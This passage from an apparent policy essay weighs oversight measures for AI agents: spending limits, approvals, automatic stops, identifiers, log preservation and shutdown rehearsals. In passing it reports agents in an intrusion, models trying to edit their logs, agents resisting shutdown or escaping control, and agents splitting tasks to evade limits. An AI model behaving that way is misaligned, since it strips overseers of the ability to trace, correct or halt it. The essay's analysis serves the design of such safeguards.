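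| Agent identification | Tracing | Privacy, stolen identities |
| Preserved logs | Tracing and cleaning up | Privacy, storage |
| Rehearsed shutdown | Stopping | Staff time, interruptions |

Preset limits follow the same principle as the SEC's Market Access Rule. They might cap how much money an agent can pay out in invoices, how many people an e-mail agent can write to, or how many records a database agent can read. A hundred agents could divide a task so that each stays under its own limit, so the limit should apply to the combined activity of all the agents that one customer or developer runs.

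A person could also approve each action, but could not keep up with these agents. At 30 seconds each, 17,600 approvals would take one person 147 hours without a break, but the agents took those actions in 108. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests holding only the doubtful action while the agent continues any work that doesn't depend on it. Approvals would then cause less delay, which would reduce the temptation to switch them off.

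An automatic stop acts without waiting for a person. Perez compares it to certified flight-control systems, some of which override the pilot, and thinks the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself and then calls a person. OpenAI says it aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". However, false alarms could cause frequent disruption. If a monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless actions, a group of agents as active as those in July would stop unnecessarily about every three days, and a company with a thousand such groups would have about 350 false stops a day. Slowing an agent down first and stopping it only on stronger evidence would reduce the disruption, but it would take longer to stop an agent that is causing harm.

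Staged release usually limits who can use a model, but for agents it can also limit what they may do. The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". However, a run of 1,000 tasks without a serious failure shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate of serious failures on similar tasks is below about three in 1,000. For example, an agent that has handled small invoices well has not shown that it can handle large ones.

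Chan and colleagues compare agent identifiers to the tail numbers on aircraft. An identifier could link an agent to the smaller agents it creates, connect incidents at different companies, and let a website suspend one agent instead of all of them. They also propose separate channels for agents' traffic, so that a service could cut agents off in an emergency while people stayed connected. But criminals could use a log of identifiers to find valuable targets, or steal the identifiers themselves. An agent that has escaped its developer's control is also the least likely to present its identifier. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers if they could distinguish those agents from ordinary software, which has no identifiers either.

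Preserved logs let investigators work out what happened and what needs repair. The Kill Switch Act would require a company to keep a model's weights and operating data once it receives an order. The company may already have discarded some of that data by then, so GovAI wants rules on what developers must preserve from the start. The logs will contain customers' documents and messages, so those rules would also have to specify who may read the logs and when to delete them.

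Rehearsals are probably the cheapest of the six measures. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends regular simulations with AI companies, government agencies and the firms that supply computing power, which could cut off a system that its developer no longer controls. McEachran's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026) also advises organisations to plan for a sudden shutdown. A tabletop discussion takes an afternoon, but proving that the switch works requires actually disconnecting the system, which interrupts service.

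These duties don't apply to agents run from countries that haven't adopted them. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026), whose headline quotes this kind of objection. The objection is strong against relying on a national shutdown power alone, but weaker against identification or payment limits, which a country's own banks and websites can require of any agent that uses their services.

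### When the costs are worth paying

OpenAI's response to the July intrusion gives some idea of the expense. It paused part of its training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Much of that went on repairing weaknesses the agents had exposed, so the same precautions might cost less for a company that took them from the start. Agents would also become less useful to users. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works on its own.

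In the worked example, there is a 10 per cent chance that the system is unsafe and a withdrawal after two months. Suppose a preset limit caps the interim harm at 300 but blocks so many legitimate tasks that the system loses 30 per cent of its benefit.

| Harm if unsafe | Value of release without the limit | Value of release with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a month | 196 | 131 |
| 1,200 a month | −24 | 121 |

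The limit is wasted on the slow system, because the harm would never have reached 300 before the withdrawal. It makes the fast system worth releasing when the regulator should otherwise refuse it, and does slightly better than the test that catches half of all unsafe models, which made the same release worth 96. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the limit is tight enough to matter. Even a burdensome limit can be the lenient choice for a fast system, since the alternative is to keep it off the market.

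### Regulating whether a system can be corrected

Most design restrictions, such as a test for flattery or bias, regulate how a model behaves. A duty to keep logs or rehearse a shutdown regulates whether anyone can correct the model when it behaves badly, and an inspector can check it without knowing what will go wrong. This avoids the problem that stopped the American car regulator from writing a standard for self-driving cars, because the regulator could not describe safe behaviour in advance. Preset limits do restrict behaviour, but only its scale. The limit on an agent's payments is the same whether the agent overspends because of a fault, a misunderstanding or a thief's instructions.

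Existing law rarely requires AI systems to have a built-in way to halt. According to Perez, the EU's AI Act has only one such requirement, the stop button, and it covers only high-risk systems. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the Act's human oversight requirement could extend further, because people who cannot usefully intervene while an agent works can still oversee it by setting its boundaries beforehand. Under that reading, a developer could meet the requirement with limits and automatic stops instead of an employee watching a screen. This would also remove the temptation to blame that employee for failures nobody could have prevented.

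Regulators cannot entirely ignore how a model behaves, because some behaviour prevents people from correcting it. An agent that edits its logs, as OpenAI's technical report found some of its models had tried to do, stops people from tracing what it did, and an agent that resists shutdown keeps them from turning it off. These behaviours are therefore the ones most worth testing for before release, even if a regulator plans to correct other faults later.

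No duty of this kind can contain a harm when a single action does all the damage. If an agent publishes working instructions for a biological weapon, *D* is close to zero, and a shutdown one second later prevents nothing. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) makes a similar distinction for systems that escape control. It recommends preparing a response for cases where people could regain control, even with great difficulty or loss. For cases where they could not, it recommends reducing the danger beforehand and making society more resilient. When a single action could do all the damage, a regulator has to decide before release which capabilities the model may have and who may use it.
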